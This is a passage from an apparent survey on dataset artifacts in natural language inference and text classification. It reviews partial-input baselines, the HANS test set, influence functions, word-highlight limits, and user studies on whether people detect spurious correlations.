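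2. Have GPT-4o make a small edit that removes the pattern but keeps the correct label.
3. Check by program that the pattern is gone, and have a second language model check that the label still holds. If either check fails, try again.
4. Compare the model's probability for the pattern's label before and after the edit. The pattern counts as used if the probability falls clearly, by more than about 3 percentage points.

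In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. The remaining 6% could produce some false alarms, because a model should change its prediction when the label changes. Edits also change things besides the pattern, and when several patterns occur in one example, the editing model removes them together. The measured fall is therefore an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern.

As a check, the search was applied to two sets of film reviews, and in each it found ten words that predicted the label, with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and BERT did not react to the removal of any of them. The model may still rely on sentiment words, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the rewritten review expressed the same opinion in other words that the model recognised. Masking such words would probably have flipped many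 predictions. A rewrite that keeps the meaning is a more useful test than masking because it shows whether the model needs the particular wording.

### Single words as input

Gardner and colleagues tested whether a suspected word was tied to a label by giving the model only that word. They used it once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, then averaged the two probabilities for the label. Since one word can't entail or contradict an empty sentence, any preference for a label has to come from the word itself.

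Gardner and colleagues assigned each word that occurred at least 20 times to the label for which its z was highest. For each label, they then compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, ALBERT gave the high-z words a higher average probability for their label than the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, another NLI dataset, the difference for entailment with RoBERTa was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to RTE having about a hundredth as much data, but the models also differed.

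This experiment links the two questions better than the others, because it shows that words with a stronger correlation in the data also have a stronger effect on the model. But it compares averages over 50 words, so it doesn't confirm that any single word is an artifact. Gardner and colleagues also caution that a word may affect a model differently in a full sentence. A model that tends to predict contradiction when the input is only "nobody" may still use the premise when there is one.

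### What a partial-input baseline proves

High accuracy from a partial-input baseline proves that one part of the input contains clues to the label, but not that a model trained on full examples uses them. The baseline is a different model that researchers train from scratch on only that part of each example, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*.

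Giving the full model only the hypothesis doesn't confirm an artifact either. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) points out that the full model has never seen an example without a premise, so its answer may only reflect the unfamiliar input.

One suggested test is to replace the premise with one from another random example. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so the correct label becomes neutral. If a model predicted entailment or contradiction before and still does, it has probably ignored the premise. Models trained on MultiNLI kept their prediction in 18% to 53% of such cases. On three reading comprehension datasets, models changed their answer more than 95% of the time, even though partial-input baselines beat the majority guess there by 32 to 71 points. A strong partial-input baseline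 is therefore a poor guide to whether a full model ignores the rest of its input.

The swap works only if random pairs are unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 pairs by hand for each dataset. In MultiNLI the assumption held for every pair, but in SNLI only 70% of the pairs were neutral, because many captions describe a man, a woman or a child who could be the same person, so they left SNLI out. A model that relies on word overlap can also pass the test, since random sentences share few words.

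In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) chose 300 SNLI examples that simple models could label correctly, most likely because of artifacts, and rewrote each premise by hand so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. For example, the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicted a premise set in a green field, so they rewrote the premise to put the girl in the Sahara. A RoBERTa model trained on full SNLI examples labelled about 73% of the edited pairs correctly, compared with 16% for a model that treats the text as a collection of words and short phrases.

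Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that full models do use the premise and that partial-input baselines are only "agnostic warning signs". Their title overstates the results. RoBERTa was 91% accurate on the ordinary test set but only 42% accurate when the edit changed the label from neutral to entailment. The artifacts may explain part of this drop, though the edited pairs may also be harder. The model apparently used both the premise and the clues in the hypothesis.

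Current language models can use such clues as well. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote new NLI examples, with the help of two language models, from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026, so none of the eight models they tested could have memorised them. There were 168 examples in the style of MultiNLI and 148 that avoided its best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. They measured how much of its above-chance accuracy a model kept when words were missing:

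R = 100 × ( accuracy on damaged text − chance ) / ( accuracy on full text − chance )

Without nouns, every model was still right on a larger share of the MultiNLI-style examples (50% to 75%) than of the others (37% to 57%). With only nouns and verbs left, removing words like "not", the order reversed in all seven models tested this way, with 42% to 59% right on the MultiNLI-style examples and 62% to 74% on the others. This reversal is the strongest evidence, because a general difference in difficulty between the two sets would not produce it. But the models were also right on 93% to 98% of the undamaged examples without clues, so although they can use the shortcut when words are missing, they do not need it when the text is complete.

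### When the baseline fails but artifacts remain

Low accuracy from a partial-input baseline proves even less than high accuracy. It shows only that one model found no usable pattern in one part of the input. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by building two versions of SNLI that the baseline can't solve, even though another model can solve them without any understanding.

For the first version, they copied each example three times and gave the copies the three different labels. They then replaced each premise with its label, the single word "Entailment", "Neutral" or "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only model can't do better than chance because it sees the same sentence with three different labels, but a model that sees both sentences can read the label from the premise and reach 100%.

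A premise-only baseline would expose this trick at once, so the second version hides the label in both sentences. Each premise starts with one of the code words A, C or E, and each hypothesis with B, D or F. The label depends on the combination:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
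| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word predicts the label on its own. If the dataset consists only of these nine combinations, both partial-input baselines stay at chance, while a full model can again reach 100%. The z-test would also fail, because each code word occurs equally often with every label.

Real datasets have milder artifacts of this kind. Feng and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI hypotheses plus the last noun of each premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, so the model with the extra word solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these examples, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The model correctly predicted contradiction, probably because children in the training captions tend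 to smile at cameras.

Feng and colleagues count all of this gain as artifact because the extra noun looks useless to people. That may be too strict, since if the last noun is "track" and the hypothesis is about a yard, the noun is real evidence about the label. The 15% is better read as an upper limit on what this pattern contributes.

### Words that matter to the task

A suspected artifact can pass every test so far and still not be one, because the task itself may require the word. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the example of a premise about a differential that compounds to a large sum over time. The hypothesis that it "will not grow" contradicts the premise only because of "not", so even a perfect model should change its prediction when someone masks that word. The same may be true of "white" in the tweets, where masking it can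 turn an insult for a group of people into a remark about rubbish.

Joshi and colleagues describe the difference with two probabilities:

- **Probability of necessity:** in an example with the word and the label, the probability that the correct label changes if another word that fits the context takes its place.
- **Probability of sufficiency:** in an example with neither the word nor the label, the probability that inserting the word makes the label correct.

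The name "Spielberg" in a film review is low on both necessity and sufficiency. It should not affect a model's prediction, so replacing it with another name is a fair test. Wang and colleagues found a model that failed this kind of test on a positive review of a TV remote, where changing "iPhone" to "ipod" made the prediction negative. The word "not" in NLI is high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because a model has to use it but should not rely on it alone. The right test keeps the word and changes the context until the label changes. For example, the hypothesis "Nobody is on the dock", which also contains a negation word, can be paired with a premise that describes an empty dock.

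Changing the context may make the task harder for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues showed this for word overlap, using sentence pairs that share most of their words but in which the first sentence does not entail the second. RoBERTa-large got 93.6% of such pairs right when they came from MultiNLI, but only 56.2% on HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on word overlap. HANS also requires the model to understand constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as certain passive sentences, so the lower score is not all due to that reliance.

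Counts and experiments cannot show whether the task justifies a link between words and a label. The z-test, for instance, also flags some links that result from grammar. Gardner and colleagues applied it to the task of deciding whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or the noun before it. The combination of "have" and "of" correlated strongly with the noun answer only because "of" hardly ever attaches to "have" in English. They did not count this correlation as an artifact, although in principle they regard every single-word correlation in a language understanding task as one.

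Deciding whether a suspected artifact is real requires a person who knows the task and the language of the texts. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) asked annotators whether, all else being equal, they would expect a word to help determine the label. Two annotators judged each word and agreed 96% of the time, disagreeing mainly over slang and abbreviations. For data such as the tweets, the annotators should therefore include people who speak the dialect in question. Wang and Culotta also trained a classifier on 200 to 300 examples to make these judgements. Its AUC was between 0.66 and 0.82, which is good enough to sort a long list of words but not to replace the annotators.

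That level of agreement is probably too much to expect for NLI, where the same word can be both legitimate and an artifact. Negation affects whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise, but crowd workers also overused it to write contradictions quickly. A judge therefore can't give a good yes-or-no answer about "nobody", and has to consider how strong the link would be in the texts the model will be used on and how the writers came to choose the word. In SNLI, "nobody is" appears only in contradictions. The word is relevant to the task, but the 100% rate comes from how people wrote the data.

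## Artifacts that word highlights cannot show

A highlight scores each word separately, so it can hide an artifact that involves a pattern across words, such as word overlap, even when every score is correct. To look for these artifacts, researchers have instead built test sets on which a suspected shortcut fails, traced predictions back to training examples, and searched the data for patterns written as code.

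### What one score per word leaves out

The table applies the equal-weight calculation from the "nobody" and "outside" example to four simple models and two words, A and B. Each score is the average output with the word minus the average without it.

| Model's rule | Neither word | Only A | Only B | Both | Score of A | Score of B | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.5 for each word | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
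| Answers 1 if both are present | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Answers 1 if at least one is present | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Answers 1 if exactly one is present | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three models get the same highlight, although one of them responds to each word only when the other is present. Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts that also depended on a combination of tokens, and LIME often found only one of the two tokens. For the model that looks for exactly one word, both scores are zero even though its output depends entirely on these two words. The R² of zero shows that the surrogate has failed, but a user who looks only at the highlight would conclude that neither word matters. Shapley values have the same problem because they equal these scores when there are two words.

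In longer texts, the scores also shrink as a rule involves more words. The formulas of Mardaoui and Garreau imply that, with a wide bandwidth and a long text, a model that requires p words together gives each of them a score of about

6 / ( (p + 1)(p + 2) )

Each word's score is 0.5 when the pattern has two words, 0.3 when it has three and less than 0.05 when it has ten. A pattern spread over ten words can therefore decide the prediction even though no single word gets a high score.

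An interaction score for the pair would separate the four models:

interaction = f(both) − f(only A) − f(only B) + f(neither)

The interaction between two words is the model's output with both present, minus its output with each one alone, plus its output with neither. It is 0 for a model that adds the words' separate effects. For models that output 1 when a condition is met and 0 otherwise, it is 1 if the condition is that both words are present, −1 if it is that at least one is, and −2 if it is that exactly one is. But a text of 30 distinct words has 435 pairs, and some patterns involve more than two words.

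MultiNLI contains a real "exactly one" artifact. Ravuru and Srivastava found that a pair is more likely to be a contradiction if exactly one of its sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". Both BERT and RoBERTa used this pattern. If a model follows the rule strictly, and the premise contains "nothing" and the hypothesis "never", LIME gives both words a score of zero. If only the hypothesis has such a word, that word scores 1, and the highlight looks the same as for a model that treats every negation as a sign of contradiction. LIME only deletes words that are already in the text, so it can't score the absence of such a word from the premise. Balancing each word separately may not remove such an artifact, so there is reason to balance pairs of words too.

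The table shows what LIME's highlights look like for four kinds of pattern.

| Kind of artifact | Example | What the highlight shows |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The hypothesis shares most of its words with the premise, which suggests entailment | Some shared words or nothing, depending on how LIME deletes words |
| Sentence structure | The hypothesis is an unbroken part of the premise, which suggests entailment | Perhaps some words of that part, but not that their order matters |
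| Text length | The hypothesis is much longer than the premise, which suggests neutral | Small scores on many words if deletion shortens the text; nothing if a placeholder keeps the length the same |
| Absence of a word | Only the hypothesis contains a negation, which suggests contradiction | The negation, but not its absence from the premise |

### HANS, a test set for word overlap

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set for three related shortcuts. A model that uses one of them predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis has a certain form.

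| Shortcut | Form of the hypothesis | Pair where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Uses only words from the premise | "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | Is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | Is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept" |

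MultiNLI's training data favors these shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs in which lexical overlap gives the right answer and only 261 in which it gives the wrong one. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model can learn to predict contradiction for such pairs and still use the overlap shortcut for everything else.

HANS consists of 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that fit together in either order, so that a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it describes something implausible. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each relevant construction. HANS does not distinguish neutral from contradiction, so either answer counts as "not entailed".

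The two halves need separate scores. As *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) explains, a model that always follows one of these shortcuts should get 100% on the entailed half and 0% on the other. Its overall accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, and all came close to this pattern. BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI, was nearly perfect on the entailed half but averaged about 12% on the non-entailed half. It got 0% when the hypothesis merely swapped the subject and the object. Its best result on that half was 50%, on clauses introduced by words such as "if" and "unless".

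HANS is also harder than MultiNLI for people. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, and three experts with a background in linguistics got 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so their mistakes do not seem to come from an overlap shortcut.

To see whether the training data was responsible, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the same templates, about 8% of MultiNLI's size, and retrained the models. Most then did very well on HANS. In a further experiment, they left some templates out of the added data. When it contained no entailed passive sentences, BERT got 0% on them. The passives that remained were all non-entailed, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, labeling passives as non-entailed.

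### Newer models on HANS

Larger models do better. Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* that GPT-4o scored 82% with instructions but no worked examples, which beat the crowd workers but not the experts. In the same study, BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 52% and predicted entailment for 94.7% of the pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava found a similar score for BERT and 74% for RoBERTa. Published scores lag behind model releases. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may well score higher.

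Size may not be the only reason for the improvement, because GPT-4o was not trained on MultiNLI for this test. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* cites an experiment in which GPT-3 and RoBERTa, both trained on MultiNLI, performed similarly on HANS. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all nouns from MultiNLI examples and found that a RoBERTa model trained on the dataset kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy. Without such training, GPT-4o kept 56% and Mistral Large 3 kept 36%. The scoring methods differed somewhat, but the gap indirectly suggests that models learn the dataset's clues when trained on it. Anyone who trains a large model on a dataset with an overlap artifact should therefore test the model again afterwards.

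A higher HANS score can also come from a new bias. When Min and colleagues added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MultiNLI. The graphs exaggerated small differences in wording, which made the model answer "not entailed" more often, sometimes wrongly. Results also vary between training runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that models with similar test scores differed widely in how well they generalised.

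Outside HANS, *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to do worse on datasets with longer sentences and less overlap between premise and hypothesis. It suggests that high overlap may explain the models' strong results on some pairs with metaphors. But this is a correlation across datasets, and pairs with little overlap may be harder for other reasons.

### Why highlights miss the overlap

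In HANS, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that even a successful highlight could therefore mark all the input words without revealing this overlap. If the highlight marks "doctor" and "lawyer", the model may have compared the two sentences, reacted to those nouns, or analysed the grammar correctly.

LIME can also miss a word-overlap artifact when a user passes the premise and hypothesis as one string. A model might predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise. LIME deletes all copies of a word together by default, so if the original pair has complete overlap, every shortened text does too. The model gives the same answer all 5,000 times, and every word scores zero.

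Scoring each position separately does not solve this. Suppose that only the two copies of "lawyer" vary. LIME replaces a deleted copy with its placeholder, so the sentences match if both copies are present or both are replaced, and differ if only one is. This is the "exactly one" rule in reverse, and both copies again score zero. If deletion leaves a gap instead, the model's answer changes only when the premise loses the word and the hypothesis keeps it. The premise copy then scores 0.5 and the hypothesis copy −0.5. A reader might conclude that the model treats "lawyer" in the hypothesis as evidence against entailment.

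### Influence functions

Instance attribution looks for the training examples that influenced a prediction, rather than the words in the input. One method uses influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017) adapted from statistics to modern machine learning models in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training example had more or less weight, without retraining the model for each example.

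Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied the method to BERT. Let L be the loss, the error that training minimises. The gradients here are with respect to the model's parameters, not its input embeddings. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the test example, using the label that the model predicted.
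2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each training example, using its own label.
3. Multiply each training gradient by the inverse of H, the average matrix of second derivatives over the training set. Apart from its sign, the result estimates how the parameters would shift if that example had more weight.
4. Multiply this by the test gradient to get the influence of training example i:

influence(i) = ∇L(test) · H⁻¹ ∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ)

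A positive score means that removing the example should make the model less confident in its prediction, and a negative score means that removing it should make the model more confident.

The theory guarantees accurate results only when the loss is strictly convex (has a single lowest point) and the model is fully trained. BERT meets neither condition, so Han and colleagues checked the scores by retraining. Removing the 10% of training examples with the highest influence lowered the model's confidence in its NLI predictions by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% changed it by 0.1%.

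They then explained a HANS prediction for the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The most influential training pairs were not about managers. One had an identical premise and hypothesis, and another had the premise "Inverse price caps" and the hypothesis "Inward caps on price". Like the test pair, they consisted of two sentences that shared words, sometimes in a different order. A reader could notice this overlap from the list of training pairs, but not from a highlight of the test pair.

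To measure the pattern, Han and colleagues plotted the word overlap of each training pair against its influence and fitted a parabola. Its quadratic coefficient is positive if pairs with strong positive or negative influence have more overlap than the rest. On 30 HANS examples, the average coefficient (in thousandths) was 3.28 when the model predicted entailment and 3.30 when it did not. On 50 ordinary MultiNLI examples, it was 0.65. When they added "not" to the hypotheses of entailed HANS pairs, the coefficient for overlap fell from 3.05 to 0.53, and the coefficient for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27.

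These figures do not show that overlap caused a particular prediction. The coefficient was almost the same whether or not the model gave the answer that the shortcut suggests. A model that had learned how passives work would also have learned this partly from pairs with shared words. Han and colleagues say that an artifact's presence in influential examples is a necessary but not sufficient condition for the model having used it.

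Han and colleagues also compared influence functions with gradient times input. The two methods agreed fairly well on film reviews but not on NLI, and they take this as a sign that word highlights are poorly suited to NLI. The disagreement on NLI may be partly due to the choice of highlighting method, since gradient times input was among the worst methods for BERT in the tests with planted shortcuts.

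Computing time also limits the method. Scoring 10,000 training examples for one prediction took about ten minutes on a graphics card, even though Han and colleagues trained only the last four of BERT's twelve layers and the output layer. At that rate, scoring the 393,000 pairs in MultiNLI would take more than six hours per prediction.

### Highlighting the training examples

Influential examples can be long, and the user still has to work out what they have in common. Training-feature attribution, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues proposed, also highlights the words in them that matter. It works as follows:

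1. Choose a test prediction, preferably a mistake that the suspected artifact could explain.
2. Rank the training examples by their influence on the prediction or their similarity to the test example.
3. Score the words in the top examples. One option is the gradient of the influence with respect to each word's embedding, which measures how the example's influence would change if that word changed slightly. Another is an ordinary highlight, such as integrated gradients.
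4. For a word-level artifact, pool the top words of many examples. For a pattern-level artifact, read the highlighted examples and look for what they share.

This can reveal overlap because training hypotheses, unlike those in HANS, usually contain some words that are not in the premise. If the highlighted words are repeatedly ones that both sentences share, it is reasonable to suspect that the model relies on overlap. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs and tested it on 1,000 HANS pairs with lexical overlap. Where the model wrongly predicted entailment, they checked whether the top word in the training examples occurred in both sentences.

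| How the method ranks training examples | How it scores their words | Top word is in both sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Integrated gradients | 80.9 |
| Similarity | Gradient | 71.6 |
| Influence | Integrated gradients | 39.5 |
| Influence | Gradient | 37.9 |
| Influence | All words count equally | 32.0 |
| Random choice | | 16.7 |

Comparing the best result, 80.9%, with the 16.7% for random choice probably overstates the benefit of highlighting. The similarity variants retrieve training pairs that resemble a HANS pair, and the two sentences in such a pair are likely to share many words, so even a randomly chosen word might often occur in both. A fairer control would pick random words from the same retrieved examples. For influence, the row in which all words count equally serves this purpose, and highlighting improved on it by only 6 to 8 points. Pezeshkpour and colleagues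 report no such control for similarity, so we can't tell how much of the 80.9% comes from the highlights.

The test also measured success by whether a word appeared in both sentences, which requires knowing about overlap in advance. Someone who did not suspect overlap would have to notice the pattern while reading.

### Questions about whether two things are the same

Pezeshkpour and colleagues found a less familiar pattern in BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. When they read the most influential training examples for questions the model got wrong, the examples often had the same structure as the test question. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the top example asked whether a certain basil was the same as sweet basil.

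They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the ten most influential examples from the ten least influential ones by their words. For half of the test questions containing "same", that word was among the ten with the highest weights. This suggested that the structure affected the model, so they rewrote every test question of the form "Is X the same as Y" in two ways:

| New question | Answers that should change (%) | Answers that did change (%) |
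|---|---|---|
| "Is X and Y the same?" | 0 | 10 |
| "Is X different from Y?" | 100 | 23 |

The second result is more serious because the model kept its answer in 77% of cases where the new question reversed the meaning. Some of the 10% in the first row may come from the slightly ungrammatical wording. As Pezeshkpour and colleagues note, the structure does not correlate with either answer in BoolQ, so it is not a dataset artifact under the definition with D and D*. Counting labels would not have revealed the problem, and balancing them would not repair it.

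### Searching for patterns written as code

When a method attributes a prediction to training examples, a person still has to describe the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava use a language model to propose the descriptions, each with code that tests for the pattern. Their search started with 625 candidates for MultiNLI and ended with ten. The table shows four that both BERT and RoBERTa used.

| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Pairs with that label that have the pattern (%) | Fall in the label's probability after removal (points) |
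|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5 | 15.0 |
| The shared words number more than half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7 | 13.2 |
| The hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| Exactly one sentence has "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" | Contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4 | 8.6 |

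The first pattern is a weak clue, since only 39% of the pairs with it are entailed, compared with 33% expected by chance. Yet removing it had the largest effect. Part of that effect may come from the edits themselves, because reducing the overlap to two words can require rewriting most of a sentence.

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the search to RewardBench2, a collection of prompts and answers that marks which answers are better. In the part that tests whether an answer stays on topic, nine of the top ten patterns were not about particular words, and most concerned length and formatting. In the safety part, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, though that link may be legitimate, since refusing a harmful request is often the right answer. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 proposed patterns passed the checks. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any model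 on these patterns, so the results describe only the data.

This approach is limited mainly to patterns that someone can write as code. A short program can check whether the hypothesis is an unbroken part of the premise, but it needs a parser to check whether that part is a complete clause. Ravuru and Srivastava say their search can't find artifacts of topic, style or meaning. Searches that label texts with concepts from a language model's activations might find some of these. One such search found a stock phrase in the training data of Tulu 3.

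## Whether people notice an artifact they do not expect

A faithful highlight reveals an artifact only if the reader recognises the marked words as a problem. In user studies, people did well when they could compare a flawed model with a much better one, or when the flaw was easy to see. They did worse when they had to find an unknown flaw in a single model. Two studies tested these conditions directly. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) varied how obviously bad the weaker of two models was. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) told only some participants about possible artifacts.

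| Study | Participants | Task | What they were told or shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, newsgroups | Crowd workers, 100 per condition | Choose the better of two text classifiers | Highlights from both models, side by side | Good at choosing the better one |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, huskies and wolves | 27 graduate students | Judge an image classifier before and after seeing highlights | A question about how the model tells the animals apart | 12 named the artifact before, 25 after |
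| Pezeshkpour and colleagues | 9 graduate students | Find planted words in film reviews | That the artifacts were specific words | Found 3.7% to 47.0%, depending on the method |
| González and colleagues | 48 crowd workers | Choose the better of two question-answering models | Highlights from both models, side by side | 95% right in an easy comparison and 52% in a harder one, with integrated gradients |
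| Adebayo and colleagues | 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model | Rate whether an image classifier is ready for use | Some knew of possible artifacts, others did not | Without that knowledge, no group rejected the flawed model |

### Choosing between two models

The crowd workers in the newsgroup study knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. For six posts, each worker saw explanations of at most six words from the original classifier and from the version trained on cleaned data, then chose the classifier that would work better in the real world. The version trained on cleaned data was the right choice because it did better on the new web pages, despite its lower test accuracy. Participants chose well with LIME and with a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. They did much better when submodular pick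 selected the posts than when the posts were selected at random.

The study had no group that saw the posts without highlights, so it doesn't show how much the highlights helped. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data and still missed the problem. But the side-by-side display also made the task easier, because participants could see that one model marked "Posting" and "Host" where the other marked words about religion. Someone checking a new dataset usually can't make this comparison, because they have only a model trained on the flawed data.

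González and colleagues suspected that such comparisons mostly test whether people can spot the model that disagrees with their own beliefs. They tested this with reading comprehension models, which answer questions about Wikipedia passages. In the easy comparison, the weaker model had learned to answer with the first occurrence of the question's last word. In the harder comparison, the weaker model was an ordinary one that scored about 20 F1 points lower than the better model. Participants' accuracy with integrated gradients fell from 95% in the easy comparison to 52% in the harder one, hardly better than guessing. With plain gradients, it fell only from 89% to 85%.

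In the harder comparison, half of the comments about integrated gradients were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues point out that these highlights may have been more faithful, in which case experts might have made better use of them. Crowd workers apparently chose the model whose highlights looked sensible. That works for "Posting", but would probably fail for two NLI models whose highlights both include "nobody" and which differ only in how much they rely on it.

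In a second, more encouraging experiment, González and colleagues asked 123 crowd workers to predict models' answers, including those of the model with the last-word rule. Participants saw the model's real answer after each question. Without highlights, they correctly predicted only 16% of the last-word model's answers and mostly failed to discover the rule. With ten words highlighted, they predicted 58% using integrated gradients and 69% using plain gradients. For the good model, they predicted 84% using integrated gradients and 79% using plain gradients, so testing only good models would have made integrated gradients look like the better method.

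Highlights can therefore help people follow a model that behaves in ways they don't expect. However, the highlights explained where the model's answer started and ended, so the marked words probably often included the answer itself. Participants could have copied it without understanding the rule.

### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could name an artifact. They trained an image classifier on 20 photos of huskies and wolves, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The task required some familiarity with misleading correlations, so all the participants were people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning.

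The students first saw ten predictions without explanations. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME's highlights for the same photos and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

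The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow rose from 12 to 25. No group looked at the photos twice without highlights, so a second look may explain some of the change, but probably not all of it, since almost half of the students named snow only the second time. The artifact was not well hidden, however. The 12 students who named snow the first time had suspected it from the photos alone, though they had also suggested other patterns. The students were also asked how the classifier worked, which encouraged them to look for a pattern.

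### Searching for planted words

The study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues is closer to a real search for word-level artifacts. They changed film reviews so that certain words indicated the label in the training data but not in the test data. There were three kinds of artifact:

- **Adjectives:** they inserted one of six neutral adjectives into positive reviews.
- **First names:** they replaced names in positive reviews with one of six common names.
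- **Pronouns:** they left male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones.

Nine graduate students with experience with similar models each searched for artifacts three times, with a different method and kind of artifact each time. In each search, they saw explanations for ten reviews that the model had misclassified. They could also type in their own texts and see the model's predictions.

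| Method | Artifacts identified (%) | Queries to the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training-feature attribution | 47.0 | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The students had advantages over someone checking a new dataset. They knew that there was an artifact and that it consisted of specific words, and they saw only texts that the model got wrong. Even with the best method, they still missed more than half of the artifacts. With influential examples alone, most gave up early, probably because this meant reading whole reviews and guessing what they had in common.

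The difference between 31.6% and 47.0% is weak evidence for training-feature attribution. Only nine people used each method, and random pairing may have given one method easier artifacts than another. The students also spent longer and queried the model more often with training-feature attribution. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that this method requires more interaction, but the extra queries may have helped. The study did not include LIME.

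### Artifacts that nobody has named

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations can reveal an artifact that the user doesn't know about. Their example is an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. They reproduced this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and with photos of dogs. They added one of three artifacts to images of a single class in each dataset: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

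They first checked which models used the artifact by adding it to images that a model did not assign to the artifact's class and counting how often the prediction switched to that class. They counted a model as flawed if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every artifact and class.

They then compared heatmaps, the equivalent of word highlights for images. If E(model, image) is the heatmap and S measures how similar two heatmaps look, the three measures are:

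known signal = S( E(flawed, with artifact), ideal heatmap )

cause for concern = S( E(flawed, without artifact), E(normal, without artifact) )

false alarm = S( E(normal, with artifact), E(flawed, with artifact) )

The ideal heatmap marks only the artifact, so the first measure should be high and the other two low. If the flawed and normal models have similar heatmaps for ordinary images, a user who has only such images gets no warning of the flaw. If they have similar heatmaps for images with the artifact, a user may wrongly conclude that a normal model relies on it. The table shows the results for estimating bone age from X-rays of hands. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high.

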